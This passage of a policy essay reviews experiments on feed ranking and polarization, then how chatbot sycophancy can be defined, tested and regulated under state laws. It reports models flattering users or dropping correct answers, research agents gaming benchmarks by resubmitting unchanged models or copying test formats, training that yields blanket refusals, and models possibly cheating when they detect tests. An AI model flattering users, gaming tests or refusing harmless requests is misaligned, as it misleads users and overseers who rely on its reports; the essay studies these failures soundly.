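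Users also offset part of the change. They became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to respond to any given post from the other side. They can also block accounts from the other side. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (2024) describes an experiment in which automated accounts with different politics followed Twitter users, and concludes that such blocking helps sort people into political groups.

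### A feed without personalisation

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report another of the 2020 experiments in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. They gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. Over three months, these people spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more political content, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The share from sources on the other political side fell slightly, from 20.7% to 18.7%. Neither polarization nor political knowledge changed significantly.

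However, the feed they left differed from Facebook's usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. In their data, untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views. The experiment therefore probably exaggerated how well Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. The changes may also have affected the results on attitudes, but Bagchi and colleagues do not estimate by how much. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues ran on the same dates.

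A newer experiment on X gives a stronger reason for caution about these null results. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some of the 4,965 people who finished had switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, and others had switched the other way.

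Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not measurably change their views. Dislike of the other party did not change significantly in either group.

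Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry by the accounts people followed. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and those who later left the algorithm kept following them, so their chronological feeds still showed the activists' posts. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to what they see, in ways the researchers could not measure.

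If the first explanation is right, a right to switch off personalisation would come too late for people the algorithm has already influenced. The null results on Meta's platforms would also be weak evidence that their algorithms have no political effect, because nearly everyone in those experiments had used the ranked feed beforehand. A chronological default for new accounts might do more, but these experiments didn't test that because they studied existing users.

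Removing personalisation does not reliably increase exposure to the other side either. On X, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and only 5.4% in their chronological ones. Democrats' views barely moved despite the algorithm showing them more opposing content, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. The chronological feed did show more posts from news organisations, 26.7% compared with 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, which favoured entertainers and activists.

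### Less hostile content

A post can be polite or contemptuous toward the other side whether or not the reader agrees with it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) changed how much of this contempt people saw.

The researchers built a browser extension that re-ordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It labelled a post hostile if it had at least four of them, which about one post in ten did.

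In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans completed the ten-day study, which changed feeds during the last seven days. For one group, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. That group's warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees compared with a control group, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%, and warmth towards the other party fell by 2.5 degrees.

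This second result shows that people can come to dislike the other side more without seeing anything it has written. A rule that required more opposing content would leave hostile posts in the feed. Seeing less hostility also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues found no effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. They also found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. Most participants did not notice that the extension had changed anything.

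*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial since then, compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. It included 9,386 Americans and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers.

| Change to the feed | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Raise posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect |
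| Raise the same posts and lower insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position | No clear effect |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | No clear effect |
| Add news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it grows in two and a half years on average in the United States. The effect was still small, since a randomly chosen user of the new rankings would be less polarized than a randomly chosen user of the ordinary feeds only about 50.8% of the time. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party.

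Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so a single result of this strength could be luck. The result is more believable because Levy and Piccardi had already found small effects in the same direction. The trial is less informative about which ranking works best. Moving constructive posts up had no clear effect unless the ranking also moved hostile ones down, but the difference between those two versions could be chance.

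The new rankings did not measurably improve empathy for the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the ranking added news or challenged stereotypes. The team suggests that negative news is unpleasant to read and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. The companies lost little of their users' time, which fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X.

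### Why the results differ

| Policy tested | Experiment | Length of treatment | Changed | Did not clearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More from the other side | Bail and colleagues | 1 month | Republicans' opinions, which moved further right | Democrats' opinions |
| More from the other side | Levy | 2 months | Dislike of the other party, slightly down | Opinions |
| Less from the user's own side | Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | Nothing among the main attitudes | Opinions, dislike, belief in false claims |
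| No personalisation | Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Time spent and content seen | Opinions, dislike, knowledge |
| Personalisation switched on or off | Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Opinions, when switched on | Opinions, when switched off; dislike |
| Less hostility | Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | Dislike, slightly down | Engagement |
| Five alternative rankings | Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Dislike, slightly down | Knowledge, empathy |

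The length of the treatment explains little of the difference in results. A week with fewer hostile posts had about as much effect as several months of the five alternative rankings, while three months with fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, so the warmer feelings may not have lasted.

The choice of posts probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post, chosen because they expected it to cause dislike. Nyhan and colleagues lowered the rank of everything from like-minded sources, and most of that content had nothing to do with politics. In their study, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%.

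Sample size probably does not explain why dislike fell in some experiments but not in the 2020 one. Nyhan and colleagues calculate that the 2020 sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of 0.019 standard deviations. The overall effect in the trial by Stray and colleagues was 0.027, so the 2020 experiment would probably have detected an effect of that size.

The results also depend on whether researchers measure opinions or dislike of the other side. Opinions clearly moved in only two of the seven experiments. In one, Republicans reacted against liberal messages. In the other, the shift came mainly from Republicans and independents whose new feed contained more conservative posts. None of the experiments found that opposing content brought people's opinions closer to those of the other side, so they don't support a mandate meant to moderate opinions. Dislike fell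 in three experiments, by one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

All seven changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whereas a law would change everyone's. If outrage stopped attracting readers, politicians and journalists might write less of it, and users with calmer feeds might share calmer posts. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect for these reasons, and because their extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. This is plausible, but people who write hostile posts could also learn to word them to avoid detection by the software. Only a platform-wide trial could show which effect is larger.

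### Whether an informed public has to change its mind

Suppose the tenant reads the landlords' best arguments against the rent cap, thinks them over and still supports the cap. A survey would find no change in her view. Mill would still count this as a success because the tenant now knows the case against her opinion, and so would anyone who wants a feed to bring opposing arguments together. Finding no change in attitudes therefore doesn't show that a mandate has failed if its stated aim is an informed public.

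Regulators should still have to show that people learn something from such a mandate, and the results on knowledge are no more encouraging. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no effect on political knowledge, even though it contained more political content. In Stray and colleagues' study, news made up as much as 15% of some people's feeds, and even those people did no better on questions about the news.

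Knowledge may be easier to reduce than to increase. In another of the 2020 experiments, Facebook hid reshared posts from some users, which removed much of their political news. According to Iyer, those participants knew less about the news than others. The difference was no longer clear once the researchers weighted the sample to represent Facebook users.

Quizzes about recent events are also an imperfect test of whether a diversity rule achieves its purpose. Someone can know who won a vote in parliament without being able to explain why anyone voted the other way. For a better test, researchers could ask supporters of the rent cap to write the best case against it, before and after a few months with a more varied feed. Opponents of the cap would grade the answers without knowing which came first. If the grades did not improve, that would seriously weaken the argument that a diversity rule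 makes the public better informed.

A defender of the mandate could reply that citizens ought to see opposing views whether or not they learn from them. Levy and Nyhan both show that changing the feed can expose people to such views. But then no result on learning or attitudes could count against the mandate, and its supporters would have to argue that exposure alone is worth the drawbacks. These include the worse experiences that users reported with added news and a possible backlash like the one among Bail's Republicans.

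In Levy's study, when people followed a news outlet, Facebook's algorithm showed them substantially fewer of its posts if the outlet was from the other side than if it was from their own. As a more modest rule, a regulator could require platforms to show posts from the news outlets a user follows at similar rates, whatever the outlets' politics. Officials would not need a list of viewpoints, and nobody would be shown posts from an outlet they had not chosen. The rule would help only people willing to follow the other side's news, but about half of Levy's participants did so when simply offered the chance.

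## Whether flattery and disagreement can be defined and tested

A rule on flattery is harder to check than a rule on how often a feed shows each news outlet. An inspector could check the feed by counting posts, but with flattery someone has to decide whether an assistant agreed with its user more than the facts warranted. Researchers have built tests for this, which work best on questions of fact, but none of the state laws against flattery depends on whether the user was right.

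### Three kinds of test

Some tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. For example, a tester asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, and the tester replies, "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney." If the model switches to Sydney, the benchmark SycEval counts this as regressive sycophancy, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains. A switch from a wrong answer to a right one is progressive sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, FlipFlop, in which similar challenges lowered the accuracy of all ten models.

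Other tests compare how models and humans judge people's conduct. Suppose a man writes that he skipped his brother's wedding to watch a football match, and most human readers think he behaved badly. A model fails the item if it tells him he had every right to skip the wedding. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng, Jurafsky and others, partly works this way, using posts from the Reddit forum described earlier. It measures how much a model protects the user's "face", the self-image they want to keep. On average, 11 models protected face 45 percentage points more than humans did.

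A tester can also give the model both sides of the same case. The man describes the wedding in one conversation and his brother does so in another. If the model tells each that he is in the right, it has fitted its verdict to the user. The models in the ELEPHANT study did this in 48% of moral conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann applied the same idea to economic decisions by writing two opening messages for each of their 30 tasks. In one task, one user leans towards sending a stranger little or nothing, and the other towards sending a substantial amount. In conversations with participants, their ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning.

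Simpler tests count how often a model agrees with an opinion the user has expressed, so they count coincidental agreement as sycophancy. If a model always favours a rent cap and half the test users do too, it scores 50% for sycophancy. A test that reverses the user's position gives it a score of zero, because its answer stays the same.

### When a model has reason to change its answer

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a model may give way to a user because it was unsure of its first answer, rather than to flatter her. Suppose a question has two possible answers, users are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent of the model's. If the user disagrees with a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the model's confidence should fall to 39%, so it should switch. A model that starts out 90% sure should still be 79% sure, so it should keep its answer. A test that counts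 every switch as sycophancy would penalise the first model for reasoning correctly.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept a false claim when it comes from the user. They gave four recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. When the instructions said that only an independent grader would see the answer, the models followed the user about as often as they did without that instruction.

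Much of what the tests count as flattery may be a model's general tendency to accept whatever appears in the conversation. The state attorneys general defined a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval. A law that required proof of that motive could miss much of this behaviour, even though a wrong answer does the user the same harm either way.

Two of these models show how measures can give conflicting results. In another comparison, half of the suggestions were wrong and half corrected the model's mistakes.

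| Share of suggestions the model adopted | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the user | 21% | 78% |
| From a source described as trustworthy | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by the first measure but much less willing to accept good evidence by the second. Each figure averages right and wrong suggestions, so neither shows how often a model gave in to a mistaken user, but the averages do limit the possible rates. If both kinds of suggestion count equally, Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 56% of users' wrong suggestions and at least 56% of their right ones, while Opus 5 can have adopted at most 42% of either. Opus 5 is therefore better when users are wrong and Sonnet 5 when they are right, a difference that a regulator would hide by publishing only one score.

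### Scoring both kinds of error

Suppose a regulator tests models with 100 prompts. In each prompt, a user states a belief and asks whether it is true. The belief is true in 50 prompts and false in the other 50.

| Model | Agrees with wrong users, of 50 | Contradicts right users, of 50 | Correct verdicts, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always opposes | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Accurate 90% of the time | 5 | 5 | 90 |
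| Never takes a side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator penalised only agreement with users who are wrong, a model that always disagreed would get a perfect score and rank above a more accurate one. Also counting disagreement with users who are right would expose this overcorrection, but a model that never took a side would still have a perfect record on both errors. The regulator therefore has to count correct verdicts as well.

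A test should also report results separately for users who were right and users who were wrong. If 90 of the 100 users were wrong, the model that always disagrees would give 90 correct verdicts, as many as the accurate one.

A rule requiring AI tools to argue against their users would be the easiest to enforce, since an inspector would only have to check that each answer contained an objection. But a model that always disagreed would satisfy the rule, and its verdicts would be worthless. Judging whether the objections were any good would require the same kind of test that a ban on flattery would.

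One hundred prompts are too few to test a model against a legal limit. Suppose the law allowed an error rate of up to 10% with each group of users. A model whose true error rate was 8% with users who were wrong would still fail that part of the test about one time in five, through bad luck in the choice of prompts. With 1,000 prompts for each group, the risk would fall to about one in 100.

### How far training can reduce sycophancy

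Training models to resist users can also make them reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, in which the user then suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of these suggestions. Models trained with the study's own method, which teaches them to reason according to how uncertain they are, accepted 64.8 to 79.6% of them and still resisted wrong suggestions well. All three models tested were small, and two of them, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, belong to older families.

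Simple instructions have a similar side effect. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models not to defer to the user, the models also became less likely to accept what a trustworthy source said, although the instructions mentioned only the user. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models). The researchers also removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, which left most other abilities intact but made the models less responsive to reliable corrections.

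In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for better training methods. For each of ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained a small open model with each one for about 30 minutes, and used the test scores to choose what to try next. The sycophancy tests covered factual answers, feedback on users' work and ELEPHANT's Reddit cases.

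In two of the sycophancy runs, the best methods closed about 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, which for sycophancy involved repeated pushback. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, although the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results. So half an hour of training can make a small model noticeably less sycophantic, but most of the gap remains.

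Similar training may also work on larger models. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 training examples to address all ten failures at once in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose the examples, so the result may overstate how well the method works.

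Chen and colleagues also found a case in which two measures ranked the same training methods differently. They ran the sycophancy search a second time, accepting only unusual ideas. The best method from this search scored higher on the benchmarks than the best from the first. But it did worse in Petri, an audit in which another AI invents scenarios and converses with the model, and was only slightly better there than the untrained model. A regulator that relied on the benchmarks would have preferred the model that was more sycophantic in conversation.

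Relying on a single benchmark is even riskier. In one experiment, agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. The agents saw scores from only one test, and their method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second test and widened it by about 12% on a third. In a similar experiment on harmful requests, some high-scoring methods taught the model to refuse nearly all requests, including harmless ones.

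A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might raise its score. In ten, it had built training data that copied a test's format. A company could do the same with an official test, so a regulator would need to limit repeat attempts and keep replacing the questions.

### How the definitions changed

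California's legislators first defined sycophancy by its effects. Until at least July 2026, the bill that became Adam's Law would have required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. A response was sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It was excessively sycophantic if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decisions or choice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a parallel bill, traces this impairment test to the state's legal definition of a dark pattern.

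That definition would have been hard to apply. An inspector would have had to establish either why the chatbot validated the child or how this affected engagement, and then how it was likely to affect her choices. Researchers have struggled to measure that last effect in experiments with thousands of adults. The definition also left out beliefs, so it might not have covered a chatbot that agreed with a girl who thought antibiotics cure flu.

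Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and the definition subjective, according to the committee's July analysis of SB 1119. They asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the clause was too vague to comply with and would invite censorship. Committee staff suggested that the bill's author clarify the definition, and the enacted law refers to disproportionate praise instead.

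The first version of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), dated 27 January, banned outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". It would probably have allowed a chatbot to call an ordinary poem a masterpiece, because nobody's safety was at stake. The final text widened the ban by dropping the comparison with safety.

| | Earlier wording | Enacted wording | Effect of the change |
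|---|---|---|---|
| California | Validation that serves engagement and is likely to impair the child's choices | Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | An inspector can judge the conversation itself, but plain agreement probably escapes |
| New York | Flattery put above the user's safety | Flattery or sycophancy | Harmless flattery is now covered, so more depends on an undefined word |
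| Connecticut | Validation put above factual accuracy or safety | Excessive praise intended to prolong the conversation | Truth no longer matters, and the company's intention does |

### Is "sycophancy" too vague for a law?

In a letter of 4 March, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to Connecticut's earlier clause. It argued that a business could not know in advance whether it was complying, because it is difficult to determine objectively when "a given output" puts validation above accuracy. This is a fair criticism of a rule that judges single answers, because you cannot tell deference from an ordinary mistake in one conversation.

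An inspector can tell the difference by testing many prompts. They could ask a chatbot the same 1,000 factual questions three times, once as a user who believes the right answer, once as a user who believes a wrong one, and once as a user who expresses no belief. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time with the neutral user and 70% with the mistaken one, the 25-point drop measures its deference. A company could run this test before release. The clause on factual accuracy was therefore among the easiest to test of those the three legislatures considered.

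Some of the vagueness about sycophancy comes from research. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds that definitions vary and that the line between sycophancy and personalisation is unclear. It cites two researchers who replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two 2024 drafts of the same paper. A legislature can avoid this problem by naming the behaviour it wants to reduce, such as endorsing a false claim because the user believes it.

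ITIF argues that users will interpret the same response differently, and that one person may find "please" and "thank you" polite where another finds them sycophantic. This is a problem for New York's law, which does not define the term. A reversal test avoids this problem because a polite chatbot says "please" to both sides, so its score does not change. ITIF's own proposal, a parental control that restricts sycophantic language, would also need a definition, since the company would have to decide which language to restrict.

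The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, objects to other features on the state's list. It says the ban on personal opinions would cover an AI tutor that said, "I think you did a great job on that answer." That sentence alone also doesn't show whether the tutor is flattering the pupil, because the praise may be deserved. An inspector could test this by giving the tutor good and bad answers to the same question. If it praised both equally, its praise would not depend on the quality of the answer.

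The memo also shows that precise rules can be bad ones. The January bill would have banned a chatbot from using "I", "my" or "me" to describe itself. Any company could have understood that rule, but it would have stopped a shopping assistant from writing "I found three options for you". Business groups in California wanted a list of specific conduct, and such a list can include rules like this one.

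### Precautions, rules and audits

One answer to the vagueness objection is to judge a company's precautions instead of each reply, as California does by requiring reasonable measures. Suppose a chatbot sends children a million replies a day and flatters them in one of every 1,000. Under New York's wording, the company might break the law 1,000 times a day. Under a reasonable-measures standard, it could defend itself by showing that it had tested the chatbot, found a low rate of flattery and worked to reduce it. But the company chooses the test unless somebody else sets one.

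An agency could set the test through rulemaking. New York's January bill allowed the attorney general to issue rules and add features to the banned list. The Business Council objected that companies would face a "continuously moving compliance target". That is a reasonable complaint about new prohibitions, but the questions in a test have to change or companies will train their models to pass them. A legislature could meet both concerns by setting the definition and the permitted error rates in the statute and letting the agency replace only the questions.

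Auditors could then run the test. The July version of California's bill required annual independent audits under rules the attorney general would write. The reports would have gone to the attorney general and stayed confidential, although researchers could have seen them under confidentiality agreements. In their letter to AI companies, the 42 attorneys general had asked for more openness, with outside researchers free to test models before release and publish the findings without the company's approval.

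The Chamber of Commerce coalition warned that audits are expensive and pointed to European rules that keep companies under continuous audit. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, suggested an audit every two years instead of every year. But companies update models far more often, and OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A short automated test before each major update would catch more than a long annual report. The auditor could check that the company had run the test honestly and ask it some of Georgetown Law's questions, such as how it separates accuracy from user satisfaction in training.

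A model might also behave better when it detects a test. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego asked California to make companies assess the risk of an AI "knowing it is being assessed and then cheating". Auditors could reduce this risk by basing prompts on real conversations, with personal details removed, and by comparing test results with a sample of the chatbot's ordinary replies.

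Testing also requires marking thousands of answers, and researchers usually use another language model to do this. Conlon and Schwardmann compared such a model's ratings with those of human assistants and found a strong correlation. A regulator would need to repeat that check regularly, because a marking model that favours agreeable answers would pass models that should fail.

### Where there is no right answer

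No answer key can settle whether the man should have gone to his brother's wedding. ELEPHANT uses the majority view on Reddit instead, but Reddit voters may not share the public's values, and the majority can be wrong. A regulator that adopted their verdicts as a legal standard would be telling companies which moral opinions their products should express.

A regulator could check a model for consistency without choosing a moral opinion. When two brothers each describe the same quarrel, the model may tell each that he is right, tell each that he is wrong, reach the same verdict whoever asks, or take no side. The first result indicates flattery and the second reflexive opposition, so the regulator should count both. A model that tells each brother that both were partly at fault has given a consistent verdict. Taking no side may be reasonable here, since people disagree about what brothers owe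 each other.

The regulator could also check the facts within a moral answer. If the answer includes a claim that the man's brother had already forgiven him, and nothing in the conversation suggests it, that is an error whatever one's view of family duty. A test could also check whether the answer includes how the other person might see the matter, which sycophantic answers often leave out.

In a reversal test, personalisation can look like flattery when users' values differ. If one woman says she wants to retire early and another says she loves her job, a good adviser may recommend different savings plans. Testers should keep the user's goals and circumstances the same and reverse only her opinion about how best to reach those goals. Some of the tasks used by Conlon and Schwardmann cannot separate personalisation from flattery, because a person who leans towards sending a stranger more money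 may be more generous. Part of the 29-point gap they found could therefore reflect useful advice, so a regulator should not set the permitted gap at zero.

A model that always sided with the older brother would pass a consistency test, so passing doesn't show that a model's verdicts are good. To catch bad verdicts, a regulator could have a panel with varied politics and backgrounds judge the same cases, then test the model's verdicts only on cases where nearly everyone agreed, such as one in which a user forged a supervisor's signature. On cases that divided the panel, the regulator could still test for consistency and factual accuracy, but it would have to leave the verdict to the company and the user.
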